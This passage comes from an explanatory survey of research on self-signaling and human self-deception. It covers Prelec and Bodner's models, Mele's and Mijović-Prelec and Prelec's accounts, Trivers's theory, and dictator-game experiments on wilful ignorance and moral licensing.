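It also depends on the assumption that one lapse proves she is bad. In real life, good people lapse too. Suppose they do so 5 percent of the time and bad people 20 percent of the time. After a lapse, someone who was 99 percent sure of her goodness would still be 96 percent sure, but someone who was 50 percent sure would drop to 20 percent. On these figures, people who are unsure of themselves have the most to fear from a lapse. Bénabou and Henkel observe that the people most zealous in affirming an identity are often those least secure in it, such as adolescents and new converts. That fits the version in which good people sometimes lapse better than the version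 in which a better self-image always brings better behavior.

### Taking restraint at face value

An agent who takes her acts at face value behaves more simply. If people chose only for outcomes, the good type would show restraint and the bad type would indulge, so she treats restraint as proof of goodness. At λ = 4, the bad type gets 4 − 3 = 1 from restraint, so she always chooses it and wrongly concludes that she is good. Her prior opinion of herself makes no difference, so there is no moral placebo effect.

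An agent can also allow for a motive for good news that it doesn't have. Prelec and Bodner describe a person who does as she pleases but suspects herself of acting for show. They call this "paranoid self-scrutiny" and doubt that it is common, except perhaps in some forms of psychosis. The table compares all four combinations of having and suspecting the motive in the two-type example. It sets λ to 4 where the motive is present or suspected, and the two types start out equally likely.

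| | How often the bad type shows restraint | Belief in being good after restraint | Average belief in being good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motive, no allowance for one (standard economic agent) | Never | 1 | 0.5 |
| Motive, no allowance (normal self-deception) | Always | 1 | 1 |
| Motive, full allowance (rational self-signaling) | One time in three | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| No motive, but allowance for one (paranoid self-scrutiny) | Never | 0.75 | 0.375 |

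The correct average is 0.5. An agent who overlooks a real motive thinks too well of herself, as the runner did, and one who imagines a motive thinks too badly of herself. Whether the motive ever benefits her on average is a separate question.

Prelec and Bodner suggest that the face-value agent "may be quite close to the truth" about people, since plenty of evidence shows that they rate themselves too highly. But inflated self-ratings have many other possible causes, so this evidence does not show that self-signaling is the cause. The face-value rule also gives no answer in some cases. Prelec's smoker would enjoy the cigarette whatever his future, so neither type would abstain for the outcome alone, and the rule gives him no way to interpret a day without smoking.

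Prelec also considers the face-value rule more realistic, but he uses true interpretations when he asks how an analyst should advise a government or a company about what its decisions would reveal. In *A Response to Prelec*, the philosopher Luc Bovens takes the model purely as a description of how people choose.

### Why promises are cheaper than deeds

People often decide how they will behave before they know whether the occasion will arise. Suppose a temptation will come with probability r, and the agent must decide now whether to make a binding pledge to resist it. The bad type loses 3 units of utility only if the temptation comes, so her expected loss from the pledge is 3r. But she learns what she is willing to commit to as soon as she makes the pledge, so she gets the full diagnostic utility immediately.

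The earlier conditions still apply, with 3r in place of 3. Under true interpretations, the types separate if λ is at most 3r, and everyone pledges if λp is at least 3r. At λ = 4 and p = 0.1, the bad type with the poor self-image resists an actual temptation about 3.7 percent of the time. But if the temptation has only a one in ten chance of coming (r = 0.1), she gives up 0.3 in expected utility by pledging to resist it. Her self-image is worth 0.4, so she always pledges.

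Pledging does not reassure her, because everyone else would pledge too, so her belief stays at 0.1. She pledges because refusing would convince her that she was bad. An agent who takes her pledge at face value does feel reassured, and at λ = 4 she will pledge however likely the temptation is to arise. Prelec and Bodner report a version of this pattern in the charitable pledges that Bodner studied for her doctoral thesis, *Self-knowledge and the diagnostic value of one's actions* (1996).

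Bénabou and colleagues show that making a promise cheaper does not always make people more generous. About 700 people in their experiment could direct €350 to treating tuberculosis patients in India, enough on average to save one life, or take money for themselves. Some of them faced a single offer of €100. Others said how much money they would give up for the donation, on a list running from €0 to €200, and a random draw then decided which price counted. Naming a high figure is cheap because the person keeps the money if the price drawn is even higher, and gives up only the price drawn if it is lower.

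When participants knew others would see and judge their choices, 72 percent of those with the list were willing to give up €100 to save a life, compared with 63 percent of those with the single offer. When the choices were completely private, the order reversed, with 48 percent for the list and 59 percent for the single offer.

Bénabou and colleagues had predicted this reversal. A less generous person who faces a single offer can look generous just by matching a generous person's answer at that one price. With a list, she has to name a generous person's full price, which she won't do if she cares only a little about her image. The reversal just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, so the experiment needs repeating. If the result holds up, the discount on promises matters most when people strongly want to look good, which in this experiment was when they had an audience.

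A resolution is usually less binding than a pledge. Suppose λ is 2, p is 0.5, and the agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she will face the temptation. If a bad type regards her resolution as binding, resolving to resist lowers her expected utility from the outcome by 0.9 but protects a self-image worth 1, so she makes the resolution. When the temptation comes, resisting would lower her utility from the outcome by the full 3, and even complete proof that she was good would be worth only 2, so she gives in.

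Prelec and Bodner apply the same reasoning to delay. A person who decides today to start a diet on Monday enjoys thinking of herself as disciplined right away, while the hunger counts for less because it is several days off. Anything else that makes the outcome less vivid, such as keeping the food out of sight, should have the same effect.

To explain why people keep making resolutions they break, Prelec and Bodner also assume that people do not foresee changing their minds. Someone who did foresee it would know that the resolution did not commit her to anything. She might still make it, because refusing to could look worse, but she could take little comfort from it.

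## How can an agent deceive itself about its own motives?

An agent who takes her acts at face value wants good news about herself, acts to get it, and fails to notice why she acted. Most of the cold-water students seem to have done this, since they denied trying to change their times. But it is hard to see how anyone could do this, because the same person would have to be both deceiver and deceived.

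Mijović-Prelec and Prelec start from an incident that one of them witnessed. A woman with nothing to show for about six years' work announced, over sherry with other doctoral students, that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend smiled and told her she was never going to finish it, and she threw her sherry in his face. She may have convinced herself that she would finish and been outraged to hear it denied, or she may have known he was right and been angry that he said so aloud.

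### Two paradoxes

When one person deceives another, the deceiver normally knows the truth and intends the victim to believe something false. Mele describes two paradoxes that arise if self-deception works the same way. The static paradox is that the student would have to believe both that she won't finish, as the deceiver, and that she will, as the victim, yet many philosophers think nobody can believe a claim and its opposite at the same time. The dynamic paradox is that, to get into this state, she would have to set out to believe something she knew was false, and knowing this should ruin the attempt.

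In the late 1970s, the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim defined a self-deceived person as someone who holds two contradictory beliefs at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. They tried to demonstrate this with an experiment that relied on people's dislike of the sound of their own recorded voice. Participants heard fragments of speech and said who was speaking. Some failed to identify their own voice, although their skin showed the kind of electrical response that usually accompanies recognition. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these people believed both that the voice was theirs and that it wasn't.

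Mele replies that a skin response is not a belief. The body may react to a sound well before the person judges, even unconsciously, whose voice it is. Other psychologists found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the response may show only that a voice is familiar.

### Self-deception as motivated bias

Mele avoids both paradoxes by dropping the comparison with ordinary lying. Deceiving someone can simply mean causing them to believe something false. Mele once deceived his son in this sense by telling him that the son's keys were on a desk, which Mele mistakenly believed himself. People can also mislead themselves unintentionally when their wishes affect how they treat evidence. On this account, a person is self-deceived if her belief is false, her evidence points the other way, and she holds the belief because her wishes biased how she treated that evidence. She need never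 have believed the truth or intended to hide it from herself.

Mele gives the example of Don, who has just had an article rejected by a journal. Don hopes the rejection was a mistake, reads the referees' comments, and decides that they misunderstood a difficult point. A few weeks later, in a calmer mood, he rereads everything and sees that they were right. Mele also cites an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than either the men or the women who consumed little. When Kunda made the danger sound mild, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The worried women may have looked harder for flaws in the article or read it less carefully, but they could have done either without planning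 to deceive themselves.

Much of the bias can come from habits of thought that also mislead people with no stake in the answer. People remember vivid evidence better than dull evidence, and when they test an idea they look mainly for cases that support it. A wish can trigger these habits by bringing a welcome idea to mind first, so that the person tests that idea.

But wishes do not always have this effect. A week before submitting the article, Don may have wished just as strongly that it was ready, yet he kept revising it. The philosopher William Talbott argued that we need an intention to explain the difference. On his view, Don unconsciously decided to deceive himself on one occasion but not the other. Mele answers that whatever led Don to decide differently could equally well have affected his bias directly. For example, he may have dreaded submitting an unfinished paper but had little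 to fear from misjudging his referees.

Mele accepts that people can deceive themselves on purpose. He imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class, expecting to forget that he made it up. Weeks later, Ike reads the entry and believes it. Economists who divide a person into earlier and later selves rely on the same kind of forgetting. But Ike's case is unlike most self-deception, and such forgetting can't explain the cold-water students, who denied trying to influence their results when asked only minutes after the trial.

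### Manufacturing the evidence

Quattrone and Tversky argued that the students who denied trying also believed, unconsciously, that they had tried, which would make them self-deceived by Gur and Sackeim's definition. Mele thinks this second belief adds nothing to the explanation. On his account, a student tried to change her tolerance because she wanted a healthy heart and believed the change would be a sign of one, whether or not she believed at any level that she was trying. Mele compares her to Ann, who enrolls in law school because she wants her parents' love but thinks she is there only because she wants to be a lawyer. The student's wish for a healthy heart could also have drawn her attention away from signs of effort, such as how much her arm hurt. She would then be self-deceived in thinking that she hadn't tried, without also believing that she had.

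Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that this applies the idea of bias too broadly. A coffee drinker who finds fault with an article has only misread evidence that someone else produced, whereas the cold-water students produced the evidence themselves. To produce it, some mechanism in each student had to register the difference between how long she would naturally have lasted and how long would look healthy.

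This shows that a bias in reading evidence does not fully explain what the students did, but not that they held a hidden belief. People shorten their stride on ice, which requires information about the ground and their own balance, yet few could report any belief about the length of their steps. The mechanism in the cold-water students could have used information in the same way. The dispute is therefore partly about what to call a belief or self-deception, and ordinary usage won't settle it. *Self-Deception*, a 2024 study of how non-philosophers apply the term, found that their judgments matched none of the classical definitions.

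Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also describe a stroke patient who seemed unaware of anything on his left. In one test, he had to say whether there was a target on either side. When there was no target, he searched for a while before saying so. When the target was on his left, he also said there was none, but he answered about as fast as he did when he spotted one on his right. Despite what he said, he had apparently noticed the target and knew there was no point in looking elsewhere. This is better evidence of contradictory beliefs than a skin response, because people choose how long to search. But he was a single patient with brain damage, and it is not obvious that he had any motive for denying what he saw.

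Mijović-Prelec and Prelec argue that if self-deception were only bias, self-deceived people should be content with their false beliefs, and the student would have had no reason to throw her sherry. They quote Kent Bach's remark that for a self-deceived husband the truth about his wife is "dangerously close at hand," so he has to keep avoiding the thought of it. Mele can explain some of this touchiness, because he allows that a husband who believes his wife is faithful may also suspect that he is wrong. Mele has more trouble explaining failed self-deception. Some of the cold-water students apparently tried to produce a good sign and were not reassured by it, but a bias that leaves a belief unchanged is not a bias.

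### An actor and an interpreter

In Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's model, an "actor" selects what a person does or says, and an "interpreter" judges that behavior without access to the actor's reasons, then produces a good or bad feeling to match. The interpreter aims only for an accurate verdict, but the actor chooses partly for the feeling that will follow, so it tends toward behavior that earns a better verdict than the person deserves.

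The model also distinguishes three levels of belief. Deep belief drives what a person does, but she cannot inspect it. Stated belief is what she expresses in words or actions. Experienced belief is what she infers from her own statement, and it determines how she feels. Deep down, the doctoral student may give herself almost no chance of finishing. She states that she will finish within the year, and her experienced belief is the confidence, if any, that she gets from hearing herself say so. She attempts self-deception if her statement differs from her deep belief, and she succeeds to the extent that her experienced belief follows the statement.

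This removes the static paradox, because the contradictory beliefs are at different levels. It also removes the dynamic paradox, because what the student infers from her words always fits how well she understands her motives. If she takes her words at face value, she assumes she wouldn't have said them unless they were true, and feels reassured. If she allows fully for her wish for reassurance, she gains little or no confidence, so she has no false conviction for her self-knowledge to undermine.

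But then it is unclear why she would say it. Suppose that before she speaks, her experienced belief gives her a 30 percent chance of finishing, and that any student in her position would say she was going to finish, whatever she believed deep down. She learns nothing from saying it, so her belief stays at 30 percent. But if she said she would never finish, she would believe it completely, because no one would say that without being sure. So she keeps saying she will finish, to stop her belief from falling to zero. The heavy gambler who never bets is in the same position.

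Mijović-Prelec and Prelec compare this to political correctness. When everyone has to express the official opinion, expressing it is no evidence of believing it, and even a small departure stands out. They suggest that the resulting doubt about what a person really believes may explain why self-deceived people are so touchy.

The model is compatible with two philosophical accounts that are usually rivals. According to *Self-Deception*, Robert Audi argued in 1982 that self-deceived people never acquire the false belief and only "sincerely avow it," while Mele holds that they do acquire it. A student who takes her words at face value fits Mele's description. One who repeats them without being reassured is closer to Audi's, although her sincerity is debatable.

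### Guessing at Korean characters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model on 85 Princeton University students unfamiliar with Korean writing. Each student classified 100 Korean characters as more male-like or more female-like and rated their confidence in each answer from one to five. An answer was correct if it matched what most people in an earlier group had chosen, and each correct answer earned two cents. The students received no feedback, but the task was not completely arbitrary, since people agreed with one another 60 to 65 percent of the time and tended to see characters with circles as female.

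The students then classified the same characters again in a different order. This time, before each character appeared, they guessed whether it would be male-like or female-like. The order was random, so they could do no better than chance. Each correct guess also earned two cents. In one group, the three students with the most accurate guesses would each win $40, and in the other, the three most accurate classifiers would.

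A student who has guessed "male" and then sees a female-looking character must either admit that the guess was wrong or decide that the character looks male after all. Calling it male will probably cost her two cents, and it can't make the guess correct, because the earlier group had already settled the answer. It only lets her keep thinking that her guesses are accurate and that she might win the $40.

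The model also covers a student who knows she is biased. Let a be the value to her of a correct guess and c the value of a correct classification, including what each adds to her hopes of the bonus. As before, λ is the weight of diagnostic utility. Suppose she would confirm her guess whatever she saw. Confirming it then tells her nothing and leaves the chance that she guessed right at one half, whereas admitting an error would reduce it to zero. Even if she is certain deep down that the character is female, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec calculate that she will call it male if

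$$\frac{\lambda a}{2} > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda > \frac{2c}{a}.$$

Their calculation leaves out that an honest answer would also make her certain that she had classified the character correctly, while confirming the guess leaves her only half sure. If we include this, λ has to exceed 2c/(a − c), and she will always confirm her guesses only if she cares more about guessing correctly than about classifying correctly. In both versions, a bonus for guessing makes self-deception more likely and a bonus for classifying makes it less likely.

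The table shows how often each pattern of answers occurred.

| Pattern | Example: first classification, guess, second classification | Bonus for guessing | Bonus for classifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Male, male, male | 43.8% | 42.2% |
| Honest | Male, female, male | 24.3% | 27.8% |
| Self-deceptive | Male, female, female | 23.4% | 18.3% |
| Inconsistent | Male, male, female | 8.6% | 11.7% |

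People sometimes change their minds about an ambiguous character for no particular reason, so not every "self-deceptive" answer was really self-deceptive. The rate of inconsistent answers serves as a baseline, because in those cases students changed their minds even though it made their guesses look wrong. Self-deceptive answers exceeded this baseline by 14.8 percentage points when the bonus was for guessing and by 6.6 points when it was for classifying. When each student's answers were tested separately, 73 percent of the students with the guessing bonus showed statistically significant self-deception, compared with 53 percent of the others.

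Closer attention to the characters doesn't seem to explain why students with the classifying bonus were less likely to follow their guesses. If it did, the students with the guessing bonus would have been more careless and should have changed their answers more often. But the two groups changed their answers at similar rates, 32 percent with the guessing bonus and 30 percent with the classifying bonus. The changes favored the guess more heavily with the guessing bonus. A dislike of admitting mistakes could explain why both groups favored their guesses, but not why the size of the bias depended on the bonus.

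The 30 most biased students had been the most accurate at first, with 66.2 percent of their classifications correct, so they were not careless. Their accuracy fell to 62.8 percent in the second round, while the other students' accuracy hardly changed. At two cents a character, the most biased students lost about seven cents each, and those whose $40 bonus was for classifying also hurt their chances of getting it. The experiment shows that people will pay something for false reassurance, but the certain loss was tiny, and the students did not see it while they were classifying.

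Confidence rose most in the moderately biased students, who confirmed about 65 percent of their guesses. The most biased students, who confirmed 76 percent on average, got no such boost, though their confidence tended to fall when they admitted an error. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that people can overlook a slightly inflated success rate but can't believe that three in four random guesses were right. If so, the moderately biased students would be taking their answers at face value, and the most biased would be like the doctoral student who keeps making a claim she doesn't believe.

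This interpretation is plausible, but nobody measured how aware the students were of their bias. The differences in average confidence between groups were also not statistically significant (3.08 for unbiased students, 3.32 for moderately biased ones and 2.92 for the most biased). The evidence for a peak comes from how much each student's confidence changed between the two rounds.

The most biased students were also especially quick to confirm their guesses. Someone searching a character for male features should take longer, so Mijović-Prelec and Prelec conclude that these students were suppressing evidence rather than sifting through it. Their speed counts against the kind of bias in which people scrutinize unwelcome evidence more closely. It counts less against Mele's suggestion that people sometimes pay less attention to such evidence, since that would also make them quicker.

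### Did I do that, or did it just happen?

A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but if you push the needle down yourself, you learn nothing about the weather. Researchers who study causal reasoning call the first case an observation and the second an intervention. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer use this distinction to explain how people deceive themselves with their own actions. A person intervenes, for example by forcing herself to track a dot faster, and then treats her speed as something she merely observed. On their account, this requires some vagueness about what happened, which is why people in the dot-tracking experiments deceived themselves only when the feedback was vague. How much the feedback supposedly revealed about their intelligence made no difference.

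Fernbach and colleagues extend this into a mixed belief model. A person divides her belief between two explanations of what she did, that she freely chose it or that it was outside her conscious control, and shifts weight toward whichever suits her. For example, suppose a woman thinks she has an even chance of having good skin in later life, hears that tolerating pain is a sign of it, and then tolerates a great deal. If her body did this without her help, her chance of good skin would be 90 percent. If she forced herself, it would still be 50 percent. Giving the involuntary explanation a weight of 20 percent puts her estimate at 58 percent, and raising the weight to 80 percent puts it at 82 percent.

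This gives another way around the static paradox, because she never has to believe outright both that she tried and that she didn't. It also fits the two effort-denial experiments, in which people's ratings of their effort moved in the opposite direction from their behavior. If they had merely failed to notice their effort, the ratings should have stayed about the same. The reversal suggests that the wish for good news affected the ratings too, which Mele's account also allows.

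Clear feedback can eventually wear down self-deception. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (2015), some participants had access to the answers on a first test and cheated, producing high scores that served as favorable evidence about themselves. They then predicted their scores on later tests, after a chance to look at the questions and see that no answers were included. They overestimated their scores on the second test and, by a smaller margin, on the third. By the fourth test, after two disappointing scores, their predictions were no longer significantly too high. Participants who had never had the answers showed no significant gap between predicted and actual scores on any of these tests.

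### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers had a different explanation of why people hide their motives from themselves. A liar who knows he is lying may sweat, shift his eyes or speak in a strained voice, and other people can learn to spot these signs. Trivers proposed that natural selection therefore favored people who believe their own falsehoods. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that believing a falsehood also spares them the mental effort of keeping a lie going.

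Trivers adopted Gur and Sackeim's definition, but Mele points out that Trivers's theory works better without it. If a liar still believes the truth unconsciously, that belief could give him away, as skin responses supposedly did in the voice experiment. A person who never forms the true belief avoids this risk. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (2026) reports a somewhat similar effect. When participants had only uncertain feedback about their own performance, their skin responses still resembled those of people who were deceiving. The researchers suggest that these participants may have partly deceived themselves, but also consider that they may have been telling a partial lie.

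According to *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, von Hippel and Trivers acknowledged that nobody had tested the main prediction of Trivers's theory, that people deceive themselves more when they are about to deceive others. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, later tested it in two experiments with 688 participants altogether. After a difficult mental task, half of the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. These participants privately became more overconfident than the rest. Soldà and colleagues (2020) likewise found that people who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their own performance. When they could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways that brought more flattering feedback, and their added confidence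 made them more persuasive.

If overconfidence is so common, listeners should learn to discount it, much as a self-aware agent discounts her own good deeds. But according to a newer study described in the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, confidence remains a useful signal because, although it may win people opportunities, ability determines who succeeds after that.

Trivers and the self-signaling theorists both say that people are ignorant of their own motives, but they mean different kinds of ignorance. Trivers's ideal deceiver has no doubts about himself, so he needs no reassurance. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's agent worries because she doesn't know what she is like, and the worry makes her own acts informative. She also needs no audience. The Princeton students had nobody to persuade that their guesses were right, and persuading someone would not have won them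 the $40. A habit that evolved for persuading others might still operate when a person is alone, but Trivers's theory doesn't obviously explain why a bonus for guessing would strengthen it.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec offer their own, more speculative reason why a mind might be divided this way. A long project such as a dissertation needs persistence, but one good day's work makes almost no visible difference and nobody else rewards it, so a person has to reward herself. If she could do so whenever she felt like it or meant well, she would get the reward without doing the work. An interpreter that judges only by what she does, without knowing her feelings or intentions, is harder to fool. Self-deception would then be a side effect of this arrangement, since she can still earn the reward with an act or statement that only looks like progress.

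## Do people give, or avoid information, to think well of themselves?

Most people would like to think of themselves as generous, so economists have looked for self-signaling in how people treat strangers. They often use the dictator game, in which a "dictator" decides how to share money with an anonymous recipient who has no say. Many dictators give some of it away, which may be because they care about the recipient or because they want to look generous, either to the experimenter or to themselves.

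### Gifts that may never be collected

Self-signalers should pledge more when they are less likely to have to pay, as in Bodner's study of charitable pledges. In *Giving and Probability*, Kellner, Reinstein and colleagues (2015) looked for this pattern among people who might win some extra money. In an online experiment at a British university and in laboratory experiments in Germany, men promised more before they knew whether they had won than after. In the laboratory experiments, men also pledged more whenever the charity might not collect the donation, even if they already knew their income.

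Kellner and colleagues explain this as signaling. If a promise has a one in ten chance of being collected, a man has to promise €50 for it to cost him as much, on average, as a guaranteed gift of €5. But he could be signaling to the researchers as well as to himself, and the theory doesn't explain why men and women would differ.

Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment in which Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter asked people how much they would pay to preserve endangered animals. People named higher amounts when the question was hypothetical than when they would really have to pay. For a restaurant voucher, the two amounts did not differ significantly, so people were not simply careless with imaginary money. Naming a low hypothetical amount for the animals, like refusing a pledge that nobody will ever collect, could damage a person's self-image, but it could also embarrass her in front of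 whoever read the answer.

The economist Zachary Grossman tried to separate signaling to oneself from signaling to others. In the dictator game described in *Self-Signaling Versus Social-Signaling in Giving*, the dictator's choice took effect either for certain or with a probability of one in three. The dictator always knows what she chose, so the lower probability reduces the expected cost of generosity without weakening it as a signal to herself. An observer who sees only the final payments can't be sure whether a selfish result came from her choice or from chance, so a dictator who cares mainly about that observer may have less reason to be generous.

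People chose generously slightly more often when their choice was less likely to take effect, but the increase was not statistically significant. Grossman found little evidence of self-signaling and stronger evidence of signaling to others, especially after excluding people who were probably selfish. The theory of self-signaling failed this test, because lowering the expected cost of a generous choice should have attracted people who were unwilling to pay the full cost. The failure is not decisive, since uncertainty can also give people an excuse to be selfish.

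Christine Exley found such excuses when she offered people choices between a certain payment and a lottery. When both options paid charity, or both paid the participants themselves, people disliked risk to about the same extent. They became more averse to risk when choosing between certain money for themselves and a lottery for charity, and less averse when choosing between certain money for charity and a lottery for themselves. In both cases, their attitude to risk justified choosing the option that paid them.

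An experiment with 128 students in Jena, Germany, compared these two reactions. The first player could send up to €10 to a second player, who received three times the amount sent and decided how much to return. The returned money was certain to arrive in one version and had a 90 or 80 percent chance of arriving in others. Half of the students also faced a version with a 50 percent chance. If the transfer failed, the second player kept the money.

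Of the 117 students who returned anything, 41 returned less when the transfer might fail, 21 returned more and 55 didn't change the amount. About twice as many students seemed to be using the risk of failure as an excuse to give less as seemed to be using it to signal generosity at a lower expected cost. If Grossman's dictators also reacted in both ways, the reactions could have partly canceled out. But some of the 21 who returned more may only have been compensating for failed transfers. A person has to send €10 to deliver €8 on average if the transfer works 80 percent of the time.

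The students then chose which version would count. Of the 55 who had offered the same amount in every version, 22 picked one in which the transfer might fail, giving themselves a chance of not having to pay their generous offer.

### Why refuse free information?

People can also protect their good opinion of themselves by not finding out whether an act is selfish. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang showed this in 2007 with a dictator game that had two possible sets of payments.

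| | Dictator receives | Recipient receives if interests conflict | Recipient receives if interests align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, 74 percent chose option B, giving up $1 so that the recipient would get $4 more. Other dictators knew only that there was an even chance of such a conflict, but they could click a button to find out. Only 56 percent clicked it. Among those who didn't, 87 percent chose option A, which paid them more.

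This is hard to explain if people simply care about the recipient. Anyone willing to give up $1 for that person should want to know whether B would help or harm them. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to click or to avoid clicking. Dana, Weber and Kuang called the freedom to be selfish without knowing it "moral wiggle room."

Only 32 dictators could choose whether to click, but many later experiments have found the same pattern. Bénabou and Henkel cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 6,531 participants, in which an average of 40 percent avoided the information.

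Avoiding the information is itself revealing, which is a difficulty for self-signaling. A generous dictator would click, so one who doesn't should conclude that she is selfish. Grossman and Joël van der Weele address this in *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), with a model in which generosity varies continuously across people. Choosing ignorance lowers a dictator's opinion of herself, but by less than knowingly acting selfishly would. Fairly ungenerous people accept this smaller loss to avoid learning that they must either give up money or see themselves as thoroughly selfish.

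A simpler example shows how a dictator can benefit from ignorance. Suppose that 80 out of 100 dictators are generous and 20 are selfish. A selfish dictator would value being certain that she was generous at $1.30, and being certain that she was selfish at nothing. If she knows that her interests conflict with the recipient's, she chooses B. Everyone else does too, so she remains 80 percent sure that she is generous. That belief is worth $1.04 to her, which is more than the extra $1 she would get by choosing A and proving that she was selfish.

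Now suppose that dictators have to click to find out, and that half of the generous ones don't, out of haste or laziness. If none of the selfish dictators click either, 40 of the 60 people who don't click are generous. A selfish dictator who doesn't click is therefore two-thirds sure that she is generous, which is worth $0.87 to her. With the extra $1 from A, she gets $1.87.

If she clicks, there is an even chance that A is better for both players. She then gets the extra $1 and full proof of generosity, a total of $2.30. If their interests conflict, she does best to choose B, which gets her only the proof, worth $1.30. Clicking is therefore worth $1.80 on average, less than not clicking. Not clicking gives her an excuse only because some generous people also don't click, for innocent reasons. If all of them clicked, not clicking would prove that she was selfish, and she would do better to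 click.

An earlier version of Grossman and van der Weele's paper, *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, reports two experiments that support this account. Many people looked at the recipient's payment after they had decided, but not before. This suggests that they were curious about it and avoided learning it only while it could have made their choice look selfish. Some people even paid to remain ignorant.

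Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech measured how much people would pay to avoid information. Their participants could open an envelope that had an even chance of containing a $10 donation to charity, and then choose between donating its contents and taking about $2.50 for themselves. Slightly less than half left the envelope closed when opening it was free. About 30 percent still left it closed when doing so cost them ten cents. Laziness could explain why people ignore free information, but it is a less convincing explanation for giving up even ten cents.

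### How much avoidance protects an image?

Self-image explains only some of this behavior. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran four studies with 4,626 participants. They repeated the original game, with smaller payments for online participants, and added a version in which the dictator's payment went to a third person instead. The dictator could no longer gain by being selfish, so she had no selfishness to hide from herself. If she wanted to look fair, she could find out the payments and choose the fairer option at no cost.

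| | Avoided information with own money at stake | Avoided it with only other people's money at stake | Share of avoidance due to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online study 1 | 67% | 54% | 19% |
| Online study 2 | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| Online study 3 | 65% | 51% | 22% |
| Undergraduates | 62% | 41% | 34% |

People avoided the information more often when their own money was at stake, as the theory predicts, but most of them avoided it for reasons other than protecting their image. Earlier researchers often estimated the role of image by comparing how many people avoided the information with how many acted selfishly when they knew the payments. In these online studies, that method would have attributed more than half of the avoidance to image. But it also counts generous people who avoided the information because they were inattentive or confused.

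To look for these other reasons, Exley and Kessler then removed any conflict between the other two people's interests. Avoidance fell by 7 to 12 percentage points, which suggests that some people dislike having to choose between others or learning bad news. Avoidance fell more when people had to say whether they wanted the information. With no conflict of interest in the game, it fell from 47 to 25 percent when the dictator's own money was involved, and from 45 to 20 percent when it wasn't.

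Grossman had earlier found that avoidance almost disappeared when people had to choose ignorance actively, perhaps because a deliberate refusal to look is harder to excuse. That result seemed to favor self-signaling. But an active choice also makes people pay attention, and Exley and Kessler found a large effect even where image could not have been the reason.

Their comparison is probably the best estimate of how much image matters in this game, but it does not show whose opinion people care about. Self-image is the natural explanation because the participants were anonymous. Bénabou and Henkel also cite a double-blind version in which 53 percent still avoided the information, though not even the experimenter could link choices to people.

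Self-signalers should also give more when they expect to be reminded of their decision. Van der Weele and Ferdinand von Siemens tested this by giving people a bracelet after they had decided whether to donate. Some would earn a bonus for coming back two weeks later with the bracelet intact, so they could expect a daily reminder of their decision. They donated no more than people who would get the bonus just for coming back. Bénabou and Henkel suggest that people may be able to reinterpret an unwelcome reminder. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory would then fit the results whether or not reminders had an effect.

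### Does a good deed excuse a selfish one?

Someone who has just proved she is generous has less need to prove it again. Psychologists call the resulting selfishness "moral licensing." Doing something good to make up for a bad act is the opposite pattern, which they call "moral cleansing."

*Moral Licensing* (Hong, Tirole and Zhang, 2026) derives both patterns from signaling. Suppose people's concern for others is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a good deed costs 0.7. People put a weight λ of 0.4 on their image, which is the average concern of everyone who has acted as they have. Those who do the deed have, on average, 0.5 more concern for others than those who don't, so the improvement in image is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This reduces the net cost of the deed to 0.5, so everyone whose concern is at least 0.5 does it.

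Now suppose a second, identical request comes as a surprise. People who agreed to the first are already known to have a concern of at least 0.5, so refusing the second no longer groups them with the most selfish people. Agreeing therefore improves their image by only 0.25, which is worth 0.1. The deed is now worthwhile only for people whose concern is at least 0.6, so those between 0.5 and 0.6 do the first good deed and refuse the second. People who refused the first request will agree to another only if it costs less than 0.6.

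Unlike moral wiggle room, this does not require people to be unsure of the effects of their acts. They know they are being selfish, but they have already shown that they are not as selfish as they could be.

Hong and colleagues tested a social version of the model on 179 students at Wuhan University in 2022. Each student could buy 30-yuan lunches for up to five sanitation workers at 20 yuan each. Five observers rated the student's generosity, and higher ratings earned the student more money. All five saw the student's decisions in the "public sphere," but only some also saw those in the "private sphere." The students made decisions under six arrangements, ranging from entirely private to entirely public.

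The model predicts that people will be more generous in public, where a good deed impresses more observers, and then rely on that good impression when they act in private. It also predicts that people will be less generous both in public and in private as the public sphere grows. Public generosity then requires a larger total sacrifice, so fewer people are generous in public, and those who are make a better impression and have less to prove in private. The results supported these predictions, and about 75 percent of the students made a set of choices consistent with the model. Overall, 59 percent gave when everything was private and 57 percent when everything was public. When the two were mixed, students gave more often in public than in private.

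Hong and colleagues paid students for their ratings to control how much an image was worth. The experiment therefore shows that people understand how one good deed can make another less necessary, but not that they care what they think of themselves. The researchers regard signaling to others and signaling to oneself as essentially the same, and apply their model to psychology experiments in which the audience is usually the person's own "inner self."

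Some experiments provide direct evidence about private choices. Bénabou and Henkel describe one with sixteen dictator games, in which people who gave more in one round tended to give less in the next. In another, people rolled a die in private to determine how much money they would have to share, and those who cheated were more generous afterward. Both results fit a concern for self-image, but people would also give less after a generous round if they had a rough idea of how much they should give in total, and cheaters may share more because they feel they have less right to the money.

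### Is it a habit of looking good to others?

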